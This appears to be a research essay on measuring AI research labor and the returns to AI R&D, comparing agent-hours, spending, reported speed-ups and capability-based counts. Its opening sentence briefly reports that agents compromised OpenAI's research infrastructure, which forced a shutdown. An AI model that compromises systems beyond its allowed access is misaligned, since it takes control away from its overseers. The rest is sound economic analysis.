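August was also an unusual month to measure. On July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. Teams had to rebuild their workflows. Any agent time spent on that rebuilding counts as research labor, although it did not improve algorithmic efficiency.

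### An agent-hour is not a researcher-hour

Agent-workdays count every hour of an agent's running time equally, however much work it gets done. Suppose an agent spends one hour on a task that would take a person six, and succeeds 35 percent of the time. On average it does 2.1 hours of human work per hour, before subtracting the time someone spends instructing it and finding its mistakes. Another agent watches a training run for eight hours, in place of a person who would have checked it twice, for ten minutes each time. It does about 0.04 hours of human work per hour.

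The changing mix of tasks makes this worse. In January, agents at OpenAI mostly produced code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, and so had technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

OpenAI published a follow-up on November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the follow-up estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs models for users.

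An hour of agent time in October was therefore probably worth more than an hour in March, which a count of hours doesn't show. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The September report also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than others, its success rates are too high.

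Agents and people do much of the work together. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Agents therefore did most of the coding when measured by code written, but about 12 percent when measured by changes completed without human help.

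Neither figure gives the amount of labor saved, and the 88 percent figure is compatible with either a small saving or a large one. If agents save a person a tenth of the time on the 88 percent of changes that need one, and all of it on the rest, people can make about 1.3 times as many changes in the same hours. If agents save four fifths of the time on those 88 percent, people can make about 5.7 times as many. Google DeepMind also said that it saw no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, which suggests that the saving was modest or that coding wasn't holding its research back.

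OpenAI similarly doubts that progress will keep pace with its own use of agents. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and it names compute as another limit. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes to tasks that agents can take over completely. Handing those tasks over doubles what the researcher gets done, but using ten times as many agent-hours on them adds nothing more.

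Copies of one model may also share a problem that Epoch AI described in very good researchers, which is that they all learn from the same experiments. A hundred copies with the same training are likely to have more overlapping ideas than a hundred people. The overlap matters a great deal for choosing what to study but little for fixing bugs, where one good answer is enough.

### Agents valued at API prices

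A second possible unit is money. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI on October 5, uses OpenAI's published data on agent use, valued at API prices. It fits a trend whose growth rate can change at certain dates, and the monthly doubling is the recent rate.

Other figures agree fairly well. In an earlier account of how its staff use agents, OpenAI reported that the median research employee's use in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level, a doubling about every five weeks. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 a day in October, up 62 percent from September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, up 105 percent. The median had about quadrupled in the roughly two months since mid-August, although it less than doubled in the last month.

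Half of the researchers used at least $2,400 worth of agents a day and a tenth used at least $23,000 worth, so the average was at least about $3,300 even if everyone below the median used nothing. A researcher who earns $1 million a year, which Epoch AI considers typical at frontier labs, costs about $4,000 per working day. By October, then, the researchers' agent use at list prices equaled at least four fifths of their pay. The same calculation for mid-August gives less than a quarter.

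OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Its direct cost is running the chips, which is presumably lower. But a lab that is short of compute could have sold that capacity to customers, so the list price may be close to the revenue it gives up. The researchers don't pay for the agents themselves, so they can use them for tasks worth less than the list price.

Growth in this spending is ambiguous in the same way as growth in pay. OpenAI says the increase can reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much, measured agent labor doubles, which is right only if the new model does twice as much research. When the price of a given capability falls, spending understates the growth in agent labor, because a dollar buys more work than before.

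Cost shares can in principle be used to count agent spending as part of research effort, but when an input grows this fast, the result depends heavily on how often the shares are updated. Suppose agents go from almost nothing to 5 percent of a lab's research spending in a year, with their use doubling every month at constant prices, or growing 4,096-fold over the year. Weighting that growth by the average of the first and last shares, 2.5 percent, gives a 23 percent increase in research effort. Updating the share every month gives an increase of only about 5 percent, because most of the doublings happened when agents were a tiny part of the budget.

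The monthly calculation uses the formula correctly, but it probably understates what agents contribute. It values every hour of agent work at the price the lab paid, though the first and most useful hours may be worth much more.

In July, METR (2026) proposed another measure based on money, which compares the results that agents and people achieve for the same spending, including compute for experiments. This avoids deciding what an agent-hour is worth. But it covers only agents working alone, and METR expects people assisted by AI to do significantly better in some cases. It also works best when more labor brings steady gains, and is harder to apply to research that depends on an occasional breakthrough, whether people or agents do it.

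### Code and experiments

One could count what agents produce, such as the code that a lab merges into its shared codebase, instead of counting inputs. OpenAI considers this easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the amount of code relates to research progress. Agents tend to make code easier to produce, so people produce more of it, including code that they would not have bothered to write by hand.

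Experiment counts are a closer measure of research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over this period, so agents alone can't explain the increase. Experiments, like papers, also vary in how much research they represent. If agents make small runs easy to launch, the count rises faster than the amount the lab learns.

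Counts of output can also miss labor that agents save. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on an internal channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handle so much of that work. This gives skilled people more time for other work, but the agents' help doesn't itself add to counts of code written.

### How much faster researchers say they are

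The fourth unit is the speed-up that researchers report. If people get twice as much done with agents as without them, each person counts as two, and research labor is headcount times the speed-up. An advantage of this unit is that it accounts for the time people spend steering agents and checking their work.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The workers reported gains of about 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, gives a figure of about 4 times.

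Some of the difference may come from the models and the people, since Anthropic's staff had access to a stronger model than most of METR's respondents. The wording of the question also matters, because METR asked how much more value people created with AI, not how long the same tasks would have taken without it. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of ordinary work. If the other seven hours of the day are unaffected, the researcher has done 17 hours' worth of tasks in eight, a speed-up of 2.1, but has produced only nine hours' worth of value, a gain of 1.1. Value is the better basis for measuring research productivity, because the dashboard would not have existed without AI and the lab would have lost little by not having it.

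Controlled experiments could replace self-reports, but they have become difficult to run. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign which tasks developers may do with AI. METR (2026) found in February that developers were choosing which tasks to submit knowing they might have to do them without AI. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment understates the speed-up. METR suggested shorter, more intense experiments, in which people are more likely to follow the rules.

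OpenAI's November report has evidence that seems more useful than a direct estimate of speed. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If the team would do equally well with the smaller headcount or without the agents, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so each person with agents counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, people. That is in the middle of METR's range.

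This gives a rough way to convert agent time into researcher time. If a researcher's agents add as much as two thirds of another researcher, and they run for 3.1 workdays per human workday, an agent-workday is worth about a fifth of a researcher's day. Agent use had grown a lot by the November report. If running time had quadrupled, as median spending did, an agent-workday would be worth about a twentieth of a researcher's day.

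The two answers together also suggest how much labor matters compared with compute. If research effort has constant elasticities that add up to one, as in the cost-share formula, losing 40 percent of staff hurts as much as losing 30 percent of compute only when labor's elasticity is about 0.41. Agents that raise labor by 67 percent would then raise total research effort by only about 23 percent. There is some reason to doubt this elasticity, because it is higher than labor's share of costs in company accounts. Researchers may overrate their colleagues relative to chips, or the labs may be paying less for labor than it is worth to them.

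Nobody at OpenAI had to make this trade, and the two medians may come from different people. Most teams would also let their weakest members go first, so 40 percent of headcount would be less than 40 percent of labor, and the true gain would be smaller than 1.67. But some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, and their answers would understate the total gain. The estimate could therefore be off in either direction, but an exchange rate close to one looks very unlikely.

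### Effective AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues avoid hours and count effective AI researchers from the computing power that runs them and the capability of the models:

effective AI researchers = K · C^γ

Here K is inference compute, the computing power a lab uses to run models for research, C is the models' capability, and γ (gamma) determines how much more research the same compute produces when the models improve. The growth rate of AI labor is the growth rate of K plus γ times the growth rate of C. If a lab triples its inference compute in a year and capability doubles, AI labor grows 4.2-fold when γ is 0.5, sixfold when it is 1 and twelvefold when it is 2.

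The formula corrects the main fault of agent-hours, which is that they ignore how capable the agent is. But γ means little without a scale for capability. One option is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Doubling that length has a clear meaning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has no natural zero, so doubling it has no clear meaning, and one can only estimate how much each additional point adds.

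In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that engineers report to estimate that each point on the capability index has raised research productivity by around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. That is below the 15 percent that their model requires for a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the reports. If engineers report a twofold speed-up after capability has risen by eight points, the gain is 9 percent per point. It would be 4 percent if they reported a speed-up of 1.4 times, and 19 percent if they reported 4 times, as in Anthropic's system card.

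The formula also lets the number of effective AI researchers grow without limit as a lab adds chips. Cunningham and colleagues address this in the next step, which combines AI labor with human labor and experimental compute. If agents can't do some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste in choosing problems, each additional unit of inference compute adds less to research effort as inference compute grows relative to the human staff. A tenfold rise in effective AI researchers can then produce a much smaller rise in research effort.

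### What happens to measured productivity

Suppose a lab keeps 1,000 researchers and introduces agents that do the work of two thirds of a researcher for each person. Its research labor rises from 1,000 to about 1,670. If nothing else limits research and λ is one, progress also becomes 1.67 times as fast, and research productivity doesn't change.

An analyst who counts only people would find that productivity had risen by 67 percent. Human researchers would look more productive, or ideas easier to find, because the count omits the agent labor that the lab has added. An analyst who instead counts agent time as equal to human time would see labor rise to 4,100 and conclude that productivity had fallen by 59 percent, which would make ideas seem much harder to find.

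The return to research also depends on how agents are counted. Suppose a lab starts the year without agents, doubles its staff and ends the year with 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, while algorithmic efficiency triples. With labor as the only input, the return is 1.6 if agents don't count, 0.9 if each researcher's agents count as two thirds of a person, and 0.5 if agent hours count the same as human hours.

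The two lower figures are probably too low, because the shortcut assumes steady progress, but agent labor at OpenAI grew mostly within a few months.

Analysts can also count agents twice. If a lab's figure for research compute already includes the chips that run its agents, adding the agents to labor overstates the growth in research effort. They have to subtract that compute from the compute total before counting the agents as labor, which they can do only if the lab reports compute for research inference separately from compute for experiments.

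### Which figures labs could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. The work comes from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Five of the metrics concern labor directly:

- randomized trials that compare people and AI systems on research tasks
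- staff surveys on how much AI raises productivity
- how researchers divide their time between activities
- the number of researchers
- the capital share of research spending, as opposed to what goes to people

A sixth measure, how compute is divided between uses, comes closest to a count of agents because it could show how much compute goes to running them.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share fairly easy for companies to track. Time allocation takes somewhat more effort, and randomized trials take much more. They suggest that governments collect capital share and compute distribution confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They also suggest that outside organizations estimate headcounts from public sources and build time-tracking software and surveys.

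Time allocation may be the most useful of these measures for estimating the value of an agent-hour. Agents free labor for the work that is hardest to automate if researchers spend the hours they save choosing and designing experiments, but much of the apparent gain disappears if they spend those hours checking the agents' work. The capital share is easier to obtain but ambiguous on its own, because it rises both when a lab replaces people with agents and when it buys more chips for experiments that people still run.

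## The same lab under each measure of labor

This section uses a hypothetical lab whose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, while its staff grows 2.5-fold and its experimental compute 3.3-fold. Staff make up a third of its research costs and compute the rest. These are round figures based on evidence that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed. The tripling comes from a study of language models from many developers, and 2.5 is the middle of a range of 2 to 3 for growth in total staff at frontier labs. The 3.3 is the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, which is only a rough guide to one lab's experimental compute. The one-third share for staff comes from the older study of training costs and is probably too high by now.

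### Labor alone, and labor with compute

With labor as the only input, the return to research is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 2.5, or about 1.2. If ability has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2 and the lab hires from a fixed pool starting with the most able, labor grows only 1.58-fold, the square root of 2.5. That halves the logarithm in the denominator, so the return doubles to 2.4.

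Including compute nearly removes the difference. Compute contributes two thirds of 1.19, or 0.80, to the growth of research effort, and staff contributes a third of 0.92, or 0.31. The total is 1.10, which gives a return of 1.00. Dilution still halves labor growth, but this lowers the total by only 0.15 and raises the return to 1.16. Even if labor didn't grow at all, growth in compute would keep the return at or below 1.38.

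Total staff may also grow faster than research staff. If research staff only doubles, the return is 1.6 with labor alone and 1.07 with compute included. Adding dilution raises these to 3.2 and 1.21.

The table also shows the same lab under the other measures. The payroll-weighted index uses an assumed 15 percent fall in quality per person, and the wage-based count uses assumed pay rises of 40 percent at the lab and 5 percent outside it. In the two rows with agents, the lab starts the year with none, and agents count as part of labor's one-third share of costs. The last two rows replace the lab's staff with a whole field, one using the growth in computer science authors on arXiv and the other an assumed growth of 3 percent a year in the census occupation.

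| Measure of labor | Growth in a year | Return, labor only | Return, labor and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Research staff | 2.0-fold | 1.6 | 1.07 |
| Payroll-weighted index | 2.1-fold | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Payroll divided by an outside wage | 3.3-fold | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Total staff, diluted ability | 1.58-fold | 2.4 | 1.16 |
| Research staff, diluted ability | 1.41-fold | 3.2 | 1.21 |
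| Total staff, with each person's agents worth two thirds of a person | 4.2-fold | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Total staff, with agent-hours equal to human hours | 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Authors on arXiv | 1.19-fold | 6.3 | 1.29 |
| People in the occupation | 1.03-fold | 37 | 1.36 |

A return of 37 is absurd, and it comes from dividing fast progress by a slow-growing count and ignoring compute. Still, one argument for field-wide counts is that labs learn from each other's methods and the tripling of efficiency is a figure for the whole field, so a single lab's staff is too narrow a match for it. The combined staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic may be a reasonable compromise. It grew about 1.7-fold in a year on the market-research estimates, which gives a return of 1.13 when compute is included.

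The compute figures are about as uncertain as the labor figures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Using 2.6 instead of 3.3 raises the return by headcount from 1.00 to 1.17, as much as dilution does. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If experimental compute grows that fast, the return is 0.89.

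The choice of labor measure matters even less if staff make up a smaller share of costs. At 20 percent, which is closer to the share in MiniMax's accounts, dilution moves the return only from 0.97 to 1.05. Cunningham and colleagues suggest checking the cost shares by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the one-third share is right, twice the researchers should give about 26 percent more research effort. If managers expect much more, labor should get a larger weight, and the choice of labor measure matters more.

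### What each measure counts and misses

If a measure overstates how fast labor grows, the estimated return will be too low, and vice versa. Some measures can err in either direction, depending on what labs are doing at the time.

| Measure | What it counts | What it omits | Effect on the estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending divided by a wage | All research money, in units of a graduate's pay | The falling price of compute; gaps between pay and contribution | Too high when compute gets cheaper, too low when labs bid up pay |
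| Authors of papers | People who publish | Company researchers who keep their methods secret | Too high when labs stop publishing, too low when AI tools bring in marginal authors |
| People in an occupation | Everyone in a census job category | The shift of that workforce into AI | Too high while AI's share of the occupation grows |
| Total staff of labs | All employees, equally | Differences in role and ability; contractors | Too low when sales jobs grow faster than research or new hires are weaker |
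| Payroll-weighted index | Groups of staff, weighted by pay | Differences in ability within a group | Too low when a lab adds stars whose pay exceeds their contribution |
| Labor adjusted for ability | Staff times an estimate of average ability | Strong recruits from rivals and other fields | Too high if the lab attracts better people than the formula assumes |
| People plus AI agents | Agents' running time, cost or reported speed-up | Differences in what an agent-hour achieves | Too low if an agent-hour counts as a human hour |

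Most of these measures also leave out the people who make training data. That matters more if Anson Ho of Epoch AI is right that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for models, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Suppose such purchases make up 20 percent of the lab's research costs and grow fivefold a year at constant prices, with staff and compute splitting the rest as before. The return by headcount then falls from 1.00 to 0.91.

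### Has research productivity risen or fallen?

Research productivity rises only if labor grows more slowly than the rate of progress. If the rate of progress doubles over two years, for example, labor must grow less than 1.41-fold a year for productivity to rise.

The lab's total staff grows 6.25-fold in two years, so progress per employee falls by 68 percent. Progress per member of the research staff falls by 50 percent if that group doubles every year. Adjusting total staff for dilution leaves a fall of 20 percent. Productivity is exactly flat if the analyst both counts only research staff and adjusts for dilution, because labor then grows 1.41-fold a year. Showing that researchers have become more productive therefore requires both corrections plus a slightly larger adjustment, or a faster acceleration of progress.

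There is some evidence of an acceleration that large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. If the pace of research rose by the ratio of these two rates in two years, labor could grow up to 1.53-fold a year without productivity falling.

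The comparison depends a lot on the dates, though. The best score among models without reasoning barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points over the following year. The 6-point average combines a flat year with a fast one, and much of the acceleration seems to have come before reasoning models could have caused it. The index also rises when labs train larger models, so a faster rise doesn't have to come from research. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress is also a very strong assumption, because it would take the lab from a threefold gain in efficiency each year to a ninefold one.

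Once compute counts as an input, the choice of labor measure can't change whether research productivity rises or falls. Experimental compute alone makes the lab's research effort grow 2.2-fold a year, or 4.9-fold in two years. If progress only doubles in that time, the productivity of research effort falls by 59 percent with no growth in labor, and by more if labor grows.

### How fast algorithms improve

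The threefold gain in efficiency is the least certain of the lab's four inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Efficiency gain a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Algorithms, at fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5-fold at small scale, 2.5-fold at frontier scale | Training on general text (pretraining) |
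| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Cost of running models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, including data |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Training compute to match a level that other models have reached |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that seem to agree, with costs halving every six to eight months. One is for training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the prices of running open models, after subtracting the fall in hardware prices. Training and running a model are different processes, so the match may be a coincidence rather than independent confirmation.

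The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It is based on the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each capability level. A developer can often match an existing model with little compute by training on its output, but that doesn't help anyone build a better one. The figure is therefore surely too high for research at the frontier.

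At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out anything labs gain by improving their data. The more troubling evidence comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. One estimate is that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales the experiments could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest depends on scale. In one comparison that Ho describes, at one level of training compute a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and with 30 times as much compute it was 26 times as efficient.

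If so, part of what looks like research output comes from buying more chips for training. The estimated return then overstates what researchers contribute, however well one counts them. Ho points out that models of automated research generally omit this effect, and that it could offset his own higher estimate of the pace. But the experiments were small, and the result for frontier models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute.

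The return varies far more across these estimates than between the two labor measures. By headcount and with compute included, it is 0.43 if efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Switching to diluted labor raises those figures to 0.50 and 2.4, but neither crosses the threshold of one. The choice of labor measure changes which side of the threshold the lab is on only if efficiency grows between about 2.6-fold and 3.0-fold a year. The standard estimate of threefold is at the upper edge of that range.

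### Whether data can choose the measure

The record of progress is little help in choosing between these measures. Erdil and colleagues found that it often isn't enough to establish that any measure of research input is better than none. The test is whether one can reject a λ of zero in the law of motion.

Erdil and colleagues used Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy, which has 66 annual observations from 1948 to 2014. Including the effective number of researchers improved the fit, but an improvement that large would turn up about 13 percent of the time even if researchers had no effect. Technology and the number of researchers had both grown so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, the 66 observations are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three independent ones would be. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes the growth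 in researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

A good fit therefore doesn't justify a particular count. Researchers may still have had an effect, since a weak test can easily miss a real one and it is hard to see where new technology would come from without them.

Their best result was for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its research input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on proposed changes. The evidence against a λ of zero was fairly strong (p = 0.004), but because this input counts experiments, even this result doesn't support any measure of labor. Causation could also run the other way, if contributors run more tests when progress looks promising.

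Stockfish also shows that the shortcut of dividing growth rates can be very inaccurate. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent, which gives a return of 2.4. The full model gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the effect of any labor measure on the illustrative lab's return once compute is included.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors and had only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field. Their median estimates of the return were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems. The 90 percent intervals include one for every field except SAT. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same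 work, gives more weight to the chess result because the chess data are much better.

For the illustrative lab, no amount of data on past progress could decide between headcount and diluted labor. With a fixed pool and an exponent of 2, labor is proportional to the square root of the number of staff N, so

labor^λ = constant × N^(λ/2)

A model with diluted labor and some value of λ therefore fits the record exactly as well as a model with headcount and half that value, although the first gives returns of 2.4 and the second gives 1.2. If the lab keeps hiring from the same pool, dilution will continue, and 1.2 is the right figure for a forecast. The right figure is 2.4 if the lab instead adds copies of an AI system that are all equally good, because they bring no dilution, as long as labor is the only input.

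### The 9 percent and the 15 percent

The practical use of all this is to judge whether AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that happens if

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains 6.5 points when its training compute rises about 2.7-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal improvement in algorithms adds as many. They also assume a return of one, so the gain per point must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

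Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Evidence from the time of the earlier release showed no clear speed-up from AI, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold one. That is 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

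The way labor is measured affects the 15 percent threshold by changing the return to research. With compute included, the illustrative lab's threshold is 15.4 percent by headcount and 13.3 percent with diluted labor. It can't fall below 11 percent on any measure of labor, because the return can't exceed 1.38. But an analyst who used diluted labor and left out compute would get a threshold of 6.4 percent, and would conclude from the reported 9 percent that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

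Faster algorithmic progress could also reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the threshold is about 7 percent when labor is measured by headcount. The 9 percent would just meet the threshold if efficiency grew roughly sevenfold a year, using headcount, or a little over fivefold, accounting for dilution.

The 9 percent also depends on how one counts labor, but this correction lowers it. Engineers report how much more they get done themselves, whereas the threshold is for total research effort, which includes compute. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the gain for research as a whole tends to be smaller. If labor has a cost share of one third, a fourfold rise in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. With the 1.4- to 2-fold gain from METR's survey instead of a fourfold one, it would be about 1 percent. The comparison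 of 9 with 15 therefore overstates AI's effect, unless agents also help labs get more out of their chips, for instance by designing better experiments. That seems likely to some extent, but I know of no figure for it.

The index scores are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which they put one point apart. Switching models would then have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. In Epoch AI's data the gap is 1.8 points, which would require an increase of almost 30 percent, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. The fourfold speed-up also comes from a report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may be the wrong distance to divide it by.

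Cunningham and colleagues leave AI agents out of the growth of research effort because they don't know what share of spending goes to running them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But if that share rose from 0.05 to 5 percent, and compute is two thirds of research costs, the increase would add only about 3 percent to research effort under the cost-share formula.

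The weakest assumption in the calibration is that the gain holds steady at 9 percent per point. If the speed-up reached twofold over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 15 percent per point, close to the threshold, or about 5 percent after adjusting for labor's share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to keep rising as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the pace of algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
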